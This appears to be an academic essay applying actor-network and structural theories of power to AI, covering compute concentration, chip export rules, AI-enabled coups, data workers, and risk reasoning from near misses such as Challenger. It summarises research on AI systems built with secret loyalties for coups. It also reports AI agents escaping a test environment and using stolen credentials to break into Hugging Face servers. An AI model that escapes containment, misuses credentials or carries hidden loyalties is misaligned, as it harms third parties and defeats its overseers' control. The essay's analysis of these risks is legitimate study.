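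The theory should also work well for large financial commitments, which are usually contracts. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, as well as some unrelated items.

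It is harder to say who gains power from these commitments. A company that has promised to pay rent for 30 years has given its landlord some power over it. But if the five companies have reserved most of the chips and data centres that will be available in 2028, a smaller lab might approach several suppliers and find that none has anything left to sell. The smaller lab would then have moved from world A towards world B because of contracts between other companies.

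A government can do the same thing to a lab. On 19 November 2026 a US rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, November 2026). Chinese labs had been able to use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Moonshot, one of these labs, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

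A researcher following a Chinese lab's computing contracts a year earlier would have found a customer and a data centre, and perhaps no mention of US officials. Now that officials have acted, Latour could treat the rule as a trial of strength and study who obeys it. But some of its effects may leave few records. If data-centre owners expect officials to refuse a licence, they may turn Chinese customers away without applying. The labs could then lose a lot of computing power without officials recording any refusals.

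### What a structural account adds

A researcher who starts from structural power would have asked about the US government before it acted, because its position in the chain gave it options whether or not it used them. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, applies Strange's idea of structural power to AI as a whole. Investors pay for data centres, data centres make more capable models possible, and investors then put in more money because they hope these models will raise productivity. Herrera points out that countries outside the frontier of AI development may use AI widely without controlling the money, infrastructure or technology behind it.

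Herrera's account also offers a way to tell world A from world B. On this account, a service is infrastructure when other people organise their work around it, cannot take part without it, and cannot replace it without serious disruption. Researchers can measure how disruptive replacement would be. Suppose two hospitals each pay the same company $1 million a year for the same AI system. One could switch to a competitor in a week for $20,000. The other has rebuilt its record-keeping around the system and would need a year and $5 million to switch. Their contracts are identical, but the company could raise the second hospital's price much further before that hospital left.

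Herrera presents these ideas as concepts and leaves the testing to other researchers. An untested structural account can list several plausible causes but leave unclear how they interact. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) name concentrated power, limited governance, market pressure and opacity as the conditions behind AI's wider environmental risks. They rely on a literature review and on six interviews, which they treat as illustrations.

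Concentrated power may reduce market pressure. A company with no serious rivals could delay a data centre until clean electricity was available, while a company with close competitors might not be able to. Breaking up a dominant company could therefore make power less concentrated but increase market pressure. A regulator would need to know which does more harm, and could learn this only by comparing markets where one is strong and the other is weak.

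### Rulers who no longer need people's cooperation

Two 2025 arguments about AI risk concern a different kind of dependence, that of rulers on the people they rule. According to both, this dependence has protected people, and AI could end it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody can seize or run a country alone. Plotters need soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep the government working and employees who do not go on strike. If enough of these people refuse, they can stop the plotters. If AI systems could do these jobs, a much smaller group might succeed.

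Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state might have military AI systems built to obey no one else. A developer might build a secret loyalty into systems that an army or government later adopts. Or a few people at an AI company or in a government might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

Replacing commanders with AI systems that always obey would leave fewer people who could refuse to take part in a coup, which could make it much more likely to succeed. Suppose that a coup succeeds only if 20 commanders all obey, and that each has a 90 per cent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, because real commanders watch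 what the others do and a coup may survive a few refusals.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a danger that could arise without anyone plotting it. They think economies and states serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them and because they depend on people to function. People steer them by, for example, voting, striking or boycotting a company. Companies depend on workers and customers, and governments depend on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence is the more important protection, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

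In their account, competition gradually removes the need for human involvement. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that lets AI decide faster. Governments face similar pressure from rival governments, and young people have less reason to train for jobs that they expect AI to take over. Each step can make sense to the people taking it. Incomes and public services might improve for years while people lost influence over both, so a researcher who measured only living standards could miss this loss.

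Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as historical evidence. These states get most of their income from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their citizens, so their rulers can pay for the loyalty of the army and the elite and have less reason to listen to everyone else. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in the same position. Using those taxes to pay every citizen an income would relieve poverty, but it could make the political problem worse by making citizens financially dependent on a government that no longer needed their support.

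The comparison only partly supports this argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so citizens can keep control of a government that gains another source of income. But Norway still needs people to work as soldiers, officials and oil engineers, so we cannot infer from it what would happen in a state that needed hardly anyone.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanism in gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption could be false. If many people lost their wages and stopped buying things, companies might lose the revenue that pays for AI. Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy in which almost all activity could eventually serve AI operations instead of human customers, but the economy would have to reach that point before too many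 of those customers ran out of money.

Latour's view of power helps explain why either danger could arise. If a ruler's power consists of what other people do, each soldier has had a small say in whether an order takes effect, and replacing the soldier with a machine removes that say. Latour rejected the diffusion model, in which orders carry their own force, because people have their own reasons for obeying. That model could become roughly right for AI systems that reliably follow orders.

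An actor-network researcher would look for the people whose cooperation rulers would still need to run the machines, such as data-centre technicians, power-station staff and the engineers who train the AI. The AI systems might also refuse orders, by design or because something had gone wrong. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and to check them for secret loyalties. Thousands of copies of one system would probably all refuse or all obey, so a few people's decisions during training could matter more than the consciences of many soldiers once did.

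The researcher would also have to ask how easily a ruler could replace each of these people, and how soon their refusal would take effect. A technician who walks out can do little to stop a coup if a colleague can take over by the evening. ASML's engineers may have no substitutes, but if they stopped work, existing foundries could keep running for some time and data centres would still have their chips. A chip company's power over labs therefore does not make it a good safeguard against a coup that would be over in a week. It might be a better safeguard against a slow loss of influence, if the company wanted to use its power that way.

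### What actor-network studies of AI have found

Actor-network studies of AI have mostly examined smaller questions than these. For *Opening the Black Box of AI*, Erbay and Joyce (2025) interviewed 20 software engineers in the north-eastern United States who design programs that compose music. Fifteen were academics and five worked in the private sector. The 45- to 60-minute interviews covered the engineers' education, their ideas about AI and how they worked. The researchers also did fieldwork at conferences and workshops on music AI.

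Erbay and Joyce found two non-human actors that mattered to almost every engineer's work. One was generative AI, mainly ChatGPT, which 15 of the 20 engineers used to write their first code and all 20 used to find errors. None knew how it worked. The other was training data. All the engineers used collections made by other people, most often the Lakh dataset of 176,581 music files, and none knew who those people were. All 20 said their programs worked best with Western music.

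An actor-network researcher could have learned all this by following the engineers. Erbay and Joyce needed more than this to reach their main conclusion, that capitalism and imperialism help to produce music AI. They write that actor-network theory left a key question unanswered, whether the non-humans in a network have a political character and how they influence it. So they turned to earlier sociology, which treats efficiency as a central value of capitalism. Because the engineers often mentioned efficiency, and some hoped to sell background music to shops or streaming services, Erbay and Joyce concluded that capitalist values are present throughout the network. They attribute the lack of non-Western music partly to imperialism.

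The interviews are consistent with these conclusions but don't test them. Engineers at a charity would probably also want code that runs quickly, and Soviet factory managers valued efficiency too. Comparing the academics with the engineers in private companies might have shown whether commercial pressure made a difference, although five is a small number for such a comparison.

One engineer gave a more specific reason for the lack of non-Western music. Much of it uses smaller intervals between notes than Western music, and labelling them takes a lot of work. The Lakh files are in MIDI, a format that American and Japanese synthesiser makers introduced in the early 1980s and that assumes twelve notes to the octave unless the user adjusts it. Researchers could trace who chose that default and why few people have paid for better labelling, and might find that imperial history is part of the explanation.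 They could also give the engineers a free, well-labelled collection of Turkish music. If the engineers used it, the main obstacle was probably the cost of labelling.

The study is relevant to concentrated control because all 20 engineers relied on one company's product, OpenAI's ChatGPT. But Erbay and Joyce do not report what the engineers would have done without it. If the engineers could have switched to another assistant in an afternoon, OpenAI had little power over them. One engineer's company also used GitHub's Copilot, but Copilot ran on OpenAI's models when the interviews took place, around the start of 2024, so the company depended on OpenAI for both products.

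Slavina (2025) finds a similar gap in the theory while discussing AI systems that help NATO and the European Union make decisions in *AI as a Political Artefact*. Slavina thinks actor-network theory describes well how such a system becomes part of an organisation's work, but has few tools for explaining why the organisation adopts one arrangement rather than another. For example, a military command and a diplomatic agency might have the same software, but the command may use it mainly for speed while the agency insists that staff can challenge its results.

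Slavina attributes the difference to the two organisations' values. Time pressure could also explain it, because a commander may have minutes to decide and a diplomat several weeks. A researcher could test this by observing the diplomats in an emergency. If they stopped challenging the software when they had only minutes, time pressure would be a better explanation than values.

### Access to the labs

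The engineers Erbay and Joyce studied could not look inside ChatGPT, and one of them complained that OpenAI did not disclose its training data. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to know who controls the strongest AI. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Latour could watch biologists at the Salk Institute because the institute let him in. A researcher who wanted to follow an unreleased model would need similar permission from the company, which could choose which meetings and documents to show.

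Sales figures would be a poor substitute for tracing connections, because two AI companies could have equal shares of the chatbot market while one of them had a much stronger model that only 30 employees could use. Davidson and his co-authors consider this kind of exclusive access one of the main dangers. A researcher would need to know who can use the model, who approves each use and whether anyone independent checks the records. Actor-network theorists know how to trace such connections, but the company holds the evidence.

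Researchers who study structure can do more from outside, such as estimating a company's computing power from chip deliveries, electricity use and planning applications. If that power tripled while public use of the company's products stayed flat, the company might be using the extra capacity for its own models, or it might have bought the capacity before it needed it. Corporate opacity can still limit this kind of research. Schön and colleagues say it kept them from giving precise figures for environmental harm. Outside evidence is also better at showing how much computing power a company has than which executive can direct it.

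An inspector with a legal right to enter could collect both kinds of evidence. Without such an inspector, a study that finds no misuse of an internal model is weak evidence of safety, particularly if the company chose what the researcher saw.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about what tracing can reveal, so a fair test would be to have both predict something that neither yet knows. The US licensing rule could be used for this, since its full effects on Chinese labs will take months to appear. One team of researchers could trace each lab's recorded dealings. A second team could do the same and also examine where else each lab could get computing power, how much would be available and how long switching would take. Both teams would then predict which labs will have to delay their models the most.

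If the first team did as well as the second, the critics would have to explain what their questions about structure had added. If the second team did better, the organisers could repeat the test with another supply shock and give both teams the question about alternatives. If the gap then closed, the problem would be where actor-network researchers usually look, which they could correct without giving up the theory. A remaining gap would support the stronger claim that structures have effects that tracing misses.

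Testing for power that nobody uses requires a different comparison. Suppose 30 labs that had only one supplier gain a second, and prices do not change. Over the next year, 12 of these labs launch products that compete with their original supplier's, compared with three of 30 similar labs that had two suppliers all along. This would suggest that the 30 labs had been holding back, even if nobody there remembered a threat. Interviews and old project files could then show whether managers had rejected such products or staff had never proposed them.

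Arguments about rulers and AI need a measure of how much rulers still depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. An auditor could also choose an order, such as shutting down a city's communications, and count the people who could stop it by refusing. The count should leave out anyone the organisation could replace in time to carry out the order. If the number fell from 200 to five in a year, the people giving orders would have become more powerful even if they had never given this particular order, and the auditor could identify the software that had replaced the other 195 people.

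## Who is missing from accounts of AI, and how an absence can be shown

An auditor can count the people who could stop an order, because they belong to the organisation that receives it. People who never voice their complaints are harder to count. American political scientists took up this problem in the 1960s, and Winner drew on their work when he argued that constructivists overlook groups with no say.

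### How to study something that did not happen

Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, criticized Dahl for judging power by recorded decisions. A council that debates a proposal and rejects it has made a decision. Nondecision-making happens earlier, when a community's values, rules and power relations keep a grievance from becoming an issue that anyone has to decide.

They took an example from a study of Springdale, a small town. The school administrators there had serious complaints but kept quiet, because rural values dominated the town, its leaders traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote, and few of those leaders were professionals. Someone who read only the minutes of town meetings would have found no sign of a problem.

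Bachrach and Baratz expected critics to object that nobody can observe an event that did not occur. They replied that researchers can still observe the grievance and the rules and habits that discourage people from raising it. This approach works for Springdale, where the administrators knew what they wanted, but it helps less with people who no longer think of asking.

Nelson Polsby, who defended Dahl's way of studying power, raised a more basic difficulty in the same year. For every event that occurs, an infinite number of others do not, and Lukes (2021), in *Power*, quotes Polsby asking which of these a researcher should treat as significant. Polsby would accept outcomes that many residents wanted and failed to get, but not those that only outside observers considered important, because the observers' choice could prejudice the results. Raymond Wolfinger added that if a theory predicts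 people will protest when left to themselves, and they don't, their silence could mean either that someone has exercised power over them or that the theory is wrong.

### Gary and East Chicago

Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) showed how a researcher could meet these objections. Crenson compared two neighbouring cities in Indiana that had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a law to control air pollution in 1949, and Gary did not pass one until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary and dominated its economy, while East Chicago had several steel companies. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its law.

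Crenson found that U.S. Steel had seldom intervened. For a long time people in Gary did not raise the issue of air pollution because they expected the company to object. When activists did raise it, executives agreed that it was terrible and then did nothing. One activist later said that a fight might have achieved something. The city acted largely because the state or federal government was threatening to act, and even then the company influenced the content of the law without taking part in the debate.

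The comparison answers Polsby's question about which missing events matter. Gary's lack of a pollution law in 1949 stands out from the infinitely many other things that did not happen there because East Chicago, a similar city next door, had passed one. Without East Chicago, a researcher in Gary might not have thought to ask why there was no law.

Comparing two cities could not establish whether the company or the party made the difference, so Crenson also used interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Strong parties usually held the issue back too, but where industry had that reputation they helped raise it, because they could use it to bargain for industry's support. Given that finding, Gary's party should have helped raise the issue, so U.S. Steel is the more likely obstacle.

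Lukes concludes from the case that a researcher who claims that power kept people quiet needs a good reason to think they would otherwise have acted, and has to identify what stopped them. His reason in Gary was that people would rather not be poisoned, as long as clean air did not put them out of work. That condition is the weakest point in the argument, because many people in a steel town might have put up with smoke to keep their wages. Researchers could have asked steelworkers in a survey whether they would want a pollution law if their jobs were safe. If most had said yes, their dependence on the company would explain their silence better than indifference to the smoke.

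### The people who prepare the data

Data workers label images, rate chatbots' answers and check material for violence or abuse. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), they do most of the labour that goes into AI, usually for technology companies that are based in richer countries and hire them through platforms such as Appen and Clickworker. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), from the German government's development agency, GIZ, lists low pay, unpaid work and mental trauma from disturbing content among their problems.

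*How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports a survey whose respondents included 57 women and 77 men, and 120 people said they labelled data. Fifteen respondents earned less than $50 a month before tax, and another 12 earned between $50 and $100. Monthly pay is hard to interpret because some people do this work for only a few hours a week. Earning $50 a month works out to about $1.15 an hour for someone who works 10 hours a week, but only 29 cents an hour for someone who works 40.

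These workers rarely appear in developers' descriptions of their own models. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model. Only 15 of them (8.06 per cent) mentioned data workers or content moderators. The researchers scored the detail in each report from 0 to 3. Google averaged 0.67 on this subject, OpenAI 0.24, and Anthropic and Meta zero. All 33 models in the sample that came out between April and September 2025 scored zero.

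Outside researchers have filled gaps in these reports on other topics, such as bias, but have published almost nothing on labour. To fill that gap, they would need developers to disclose how many people labelled data, in which countries and for which tasks. Without that disclosure, it is also hard to say how many data workers there are.

Developers have sometimes published more about their data workers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic's researchers reported that their data workers all lived in the United States, that 68 per cent were White and that more than 70 per cent had a degree. The 2022 paper shows that a developer can collect this information. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic said in general terms that it works with data work platforms, which are responsible for engaging and managing the workers. The change does not prove that Anthropic was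 hiding anything, because a research paper and a product document serve different purposes.

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies often evaluate social impact only if doing so helps to sell the product, affects business results or is required by regulators. The researchers attribute the silence about labour partly to a lack of reliable methods. Such methods may be lacking for measuring psychological harm, but a developer does not need a new method to publish an hourly wage, although it may have to get the figure from contractors who might not want to disclose it.

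A comparison like Crenson's could help separate these explanations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 measures of openness, one of which covers data workers' pay, location and legal protections. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, although the researchers had also changed many of the measures. If two developers used the same labelling contractor and only one published what the workers earned, the contractor's secrecy could not explain why the other did not.

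Data workers have spoken up for themselves. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) describes workers who, after losing their jobs, publicly denounced their conditions and took legal action to win recognition for their skills, and it warns that calling such people "invisible" can undermine their campaign. Star's phrase "invisible work" needs care here, since developers may leave out people who are protesting publicly. These workers meet even Polsby's standard, because they have openly pursued something they have not obtained.

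*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that several developer teams have experimented with new pay structures, mental health support and better communication between engineers and data workers. A researcher could find out whether these teams acted after workers complained, after a journalist investigated or before either happened.

### Research that nobody pays for

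Sociologists of science, including David Hess and Scott Frickel, use the term "undone science" for research that affected groups want but that nobody funds or carries out. A gap in knowledge that no group wants filled does not count as undone science.

Suppose an association of content moderators asks for a ten-year study comparing their mental health with that of call-centre workers in the same city. If universities consider the study too expensive and employers refuse to share their records, the letters and the rejected grant application will show what is missing. Because the moderators chose the question themselves, the request answers Polsby's worry about outsiders choosing it. But the rejection does not show that a funder wanted to protect the employers, because funders reject many good proposals. A researcher would have to check whether funders paid for similar studies of less sensitive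 jobs.

One person from a non-profit organisation told Reuel and colleagues that people without technical training need ways to translate their experiences. This matters because a group can ask for research only if its members suspect the cause of their problem. If a clinic's chatbot handles a patient's language poorly and gives bad advice, the patient may blame the clinic and never learn that it used a chatbot.

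### Who helped to write Europe's code of practice

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts wrote it and took comments from about a thousand participants, including AI developers, businesses that use their models, civil society organisations, copyright holders and academics. The experts also held separate workshops with the developers.

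Data workers had no category of their own. Someone labelling images in Cairo could influence the code only if a participating organisation argued for their interests. By contrast, copyright holders, who also supply material from which models learn, took part under their own name, and the code has a chapter on copyright.

The AI Act already required developers to have a copyright policy but had no similar requirement about data workers' pay, so the chapter does not necessarily exist because copyright holders were present. To find out when data workers dropped out, a researcher would have to go back to the negotiations over the Act, and perhaps to the years before, when publishers had lobbyists in Brussels and data workers mostly did not.

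The code's treatment of discrimination is better documented. Under an earlier draft, developers of the most capable models were to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of risks that developers could consider, and civil society groups objected. Anyone can find this decision by comparing the drafts, but the comparison can't reveal an issue that no draft mentioned.

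Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code were slightly more open than others. Most of the difference came from information about how companies distribute their models and what uses they allow, so we can learn little from it about data workers. The code was also only a few months old.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

People inside an AI company can also keep quiet. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, covers both sides of the dispute.

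In July OpenAI had revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. He also said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

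The three accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. They also feared that the company's internal and public statements about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, but it gave no further details.

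The reason for the dismissals and their effect on other staff are separate matters. To judge the reason, an investigator would need to see what the researchers shared and how OpenAI had treated employees who broke the same rules in other circumstances, for example by sending similar material to a business partner. OpenAI's account would be more likely if those employees had also lost their jobs, and the researchers' account would be more likely if they had received a warning instead.

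But colleagues may become more cautious even if OpenAI is telling the truth about its reasons. U.S. Steel's reputation kept people in Gary quiet without the company doing much. Similarly, an employee who does not know exactly which rule the three researchers broke may decide it is safest not to talk to METR at all. The letter and the publicity may also have encouraged others to speak.

A drop in safety complaints after October could mean that there were fewer problems or that staff were less willing to report them. Comparing complaints with problems found by an outside evaluator would help distinguish the two. Suppose the evaluator finds 20 serious problems at OpenAI in the year before the dismissals and 20 in the year after. If staff had already reported 15 of the first 20 but only five of the second, and the share reported at a similar company had not changed, this would be good evidence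 that OpenAI staff had become less willing to speak. Confidential interviews could then establish whether they had noticed the 15 unreported problems in the second year and, if so, why they had said nothing.

### Present victims and future people

People who agree that AI companies leave out those they affect still disagree about which absent people matter most. Some critics think that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from people whom AI is already harming. *Big bang, low bar* discusses one example, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects that wealthy people in the global North have set the priorities. It accuses them of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering", and points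 to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predated large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that future people matter morally and have no political voice, since they cannot vote or lobby. There could also be very many of them. If the world's population stayed at 8 billion and people lived for 80 years, about a trillion people would be born over the next 10,000 years.

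If humanity became extinct, future people would never exist, and some philosophers deny that someone who never exists can lose anything. This objection does not apply to future people who exist but live under a government that AI has made impossible to remove. Extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time, including data workers, so the objection does not remove every reason to worry about extinction.

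The two groups also differ in how far they can correct those who speak for them. African data workers can object to being called invisible, but future people cannot reject what a philosopher says on their behalf, any more than the scallops could at St Brieuc. It is a guess that future people would want people to settle other planets. It takes much less guesswork to say that they would not want to be poisoned, and Crenson assumed no more than this about people in Gary.

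Researchers can test whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

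All participants then rated various risks. Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did. In the third, every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

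In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. It did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants, so chance is a reasonable explanation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also doubt that warnings about extinction affect the public much, arguing that they have not produced lasting mobilisation and that concern rises more when people hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health.

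These findings count against the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They do not show what happens in parliaments or at research funders. A survey respondent can give every risk the highest score, but a committee with time for six hearings or a funder with a limited budget has to leave something out.

Crenson's evidence from city politics supports both sides. City leaders concerned with attracting business tended to ignore dirty air, so one issue could push out another. But he also found that issues affecting everyone tended to promote one another. If AI policy works the same way, legislators who take up extinction might also become more willing to consider data workers' conditions. A researcher could test this by comparing committees that held hearings on extinction with similar committees that did not, counting each one's hearings on present harms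 over the following two years.

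## Whether the method can weigh an AI catastrophe that has not happened

An AI catastrophe has no victims yet and may never have any, so a committee holding a hearing on extinction cannot call one as a witness, the way it could call a data worker to a hearing on data workers' pay. For actor-network theory, this is a theoretical problem as well as a shortage of evidence, because Latour's philosophy seems to leave no room for things that could happen but have not.

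### Actors with nothing in reserve

Latour set out that philosophy in "Irreductions", the second part of his 1984 book on Pasteur. He holds that whatever resists a trial of strength is real, and that actors have no inner core that already contains what they will do next. In *Prince of Networks* (2009), the philosopher Graham Harman accepts the label "actualism" for this view. Elder-Vass uses the same label as a criticism.

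Harman illustrates Latour's objection to the idea of potential with the atomic bomb. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot worked on nuclear chain reactions before the Second World War, so a historian might call him the bomb's potential father. Latour would reject the phrase because the bomb did not already exist within Joliot, or even within Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built it. Oppenheimer had to bring together uranium, metallurgists, security guards, government money and much else. Latour thinks people who talk about potential take credit for such work before anyone has done it.

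This demand is useful when someone says that an AI model "could cause a pandemic". A pandemic would also require a person who wanted one, a laboratory, materials, and a failure by everyone whose job is to prevent it. But if a regulator follows Latour and treats the danger as real only once all of these are in place, the regulator will recognise it too late.

Aristotle raised a similar objection against the Megarians, a Greek school who held that a thing can do only what it is doing now. A builder who has stopped for lunch would be unable to build, and someone sitting down could never stand up. Harman agrees with the Megarians and Latour that only actual things exist, but thinks they are wrong to equate what a thing actually is with its relations. If a man is only his present relations, including his relation to the sofa he is sitting on, no part of him is left over to stand up. Harman, who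 taught in Cairo, also imagines moving to Iowa to become a carpenter. The person who picks up the tools cannot be the professor-in-Egypt, because that combination no longer exists.

Harman also gives Latour's best reply, which is that people do not stand up by drawing on a store of potential. Their nerves act on their muscles, which shift their weight onto a hard floor, so even this small change depends on a series of allies. The reply explains where the change comes from, but a sack of flour on the same sofa would not get up, however hard the floor, because it lacks the nerves and muscles that the man already had while sitting.

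A follower of Latour can accept this, since nerves and muscles are also actors with connections that a researcher can trace. Harman makes nearly the same distinction, between the parts a thing needs to exist and the outside allies it can do without. *The Surplus of Objects* (Carrigan, 2017) quotes a later book in which Harman adds that an object is "less than its current actions", meaning that none of its dealings captures everything it is.

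For someone assessing risk, the two positions differ less than they seem to. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge could carry a 40-tonne lorry can inspect the steel and load a similar bridge until it bends. Neither step requires believing in hidden potential. Harman's view adds a warning that the bridge may have properties no test has revealed, but it does not help the engineer estimate how likely those properties are to matter.

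### What ten quiet years can show

Suppose that an AI catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, whatever happened the year before. The chance of ten years without one is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 per cent. If there were no danger, ten years without a catastrophe would be certain. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should therefore still put the chance that the danger is real at about 47 per cent after those ten years. It would take 69 years without a catastrophe to halve the odds that the danger is real.

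Years without a catastrophe are much stronger evidence against forecasts of high risk than against forecasts of low risk. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe were 30 per cent, the chance of ten years without one would be less than 3 per cent, so anyone who had made that forecast ought to give it up.

Both calculations assume that the danger stays the same, which is a poor assumption for AI. The ten years to 2026 include several in which no AI system could reliably write a short computer program, and we can learn little from those years about systems that can. Human extinction is also difficult to assess from past records because nobody would survive to record it. Any record that people can read will therefore contain no human extinction, and philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the record as evidence.

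Actor-network researchers can reply that they need not wait for a disaster, because a danger often leaves other traces, such as near misses. If one near miss in 100 turned into a catastrophe, a 1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe would imply about one near miss a year, and the chance of ten years without a near miss would be only about 1 in 22,000. A researcher who looked thoroughly for near misses and found none would therefore have learned far more than one who only counted catastrophes.

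Even if the researcher does find ten near misses, the assumption that one in 100 becomes a catastrophe is still open to dispute. If only one in 10,000 does, the same ten incidents imply a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent. A researcher could trace in detail the escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company disclosed in July 2026. This would show how the agents got out and which obstacles still stood between that incident and a much worse one, but not how often such obstacles fail.

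Drills and safety cases also leave traces. A drill can show how long staff take to shut a system down. A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough to use, and a researcher can find out who supplied each assumption and whether anybody checked it. But some traces show only what people expect, as the bomber's wing formula showed what planners believed about Soviet missiles. A company might hold many drills because its systems are dangerous or because its managers are careful.

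### What NASA learned from its near misses

Near misses can also reassure people who should be worried. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied one such case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986, and it broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the joint's rubber O-rings failed to seal it.

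Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. Vaughan went through NASA's records and found that its managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people had concluded that they knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. When engineers first saw the damage, they investigated it, decided that the joint had a sufficient margin and a backup ring, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. Later damage seemed normal, and somewhat worse damage seemed only slightly beyond normal. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

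By then, shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, found that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 per flight. Managers tended to give the lower estimates of the risk. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79 per cent chance if the true figure was 1 in 100, and was almost certain if it was 1 in 100,000. The safe flights therefore did little to settle the disagreement.

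The O-ring records were more informative. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying in such cold weather. The discussion centred on flights with O-ring damage, and because some of these had taken place in warm weather, temperature did not seem to matter much. The pattern became clear only when the commission later added the flights without damage. All four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or below had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

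A researcher who had followed NASA's engineers in 1985 would easily have found the O-ring reports. The researcher could also have followed the rule of symmetry and explained why the engineers accepted the damage, leaving aside whether they were right to. Vaughan's explanation is good, but she wrote it knowing that an O-ring failure had destroyed Challenger.

In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam struck its wing. Vaughan worked with the investigators and found that NASA had come to accept foam strikes much as it had accepted damaged O-rings. This makes Vaughan's explanation more convincing. However, we do not know how many organisations get used to odd results and never have a disaster. Without knowing that, nobody can say how much the habit raises the risk, just as nobody could judge the effect of temperature without data from the flights with undamaged O-rings.

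### Aircraft and reactors

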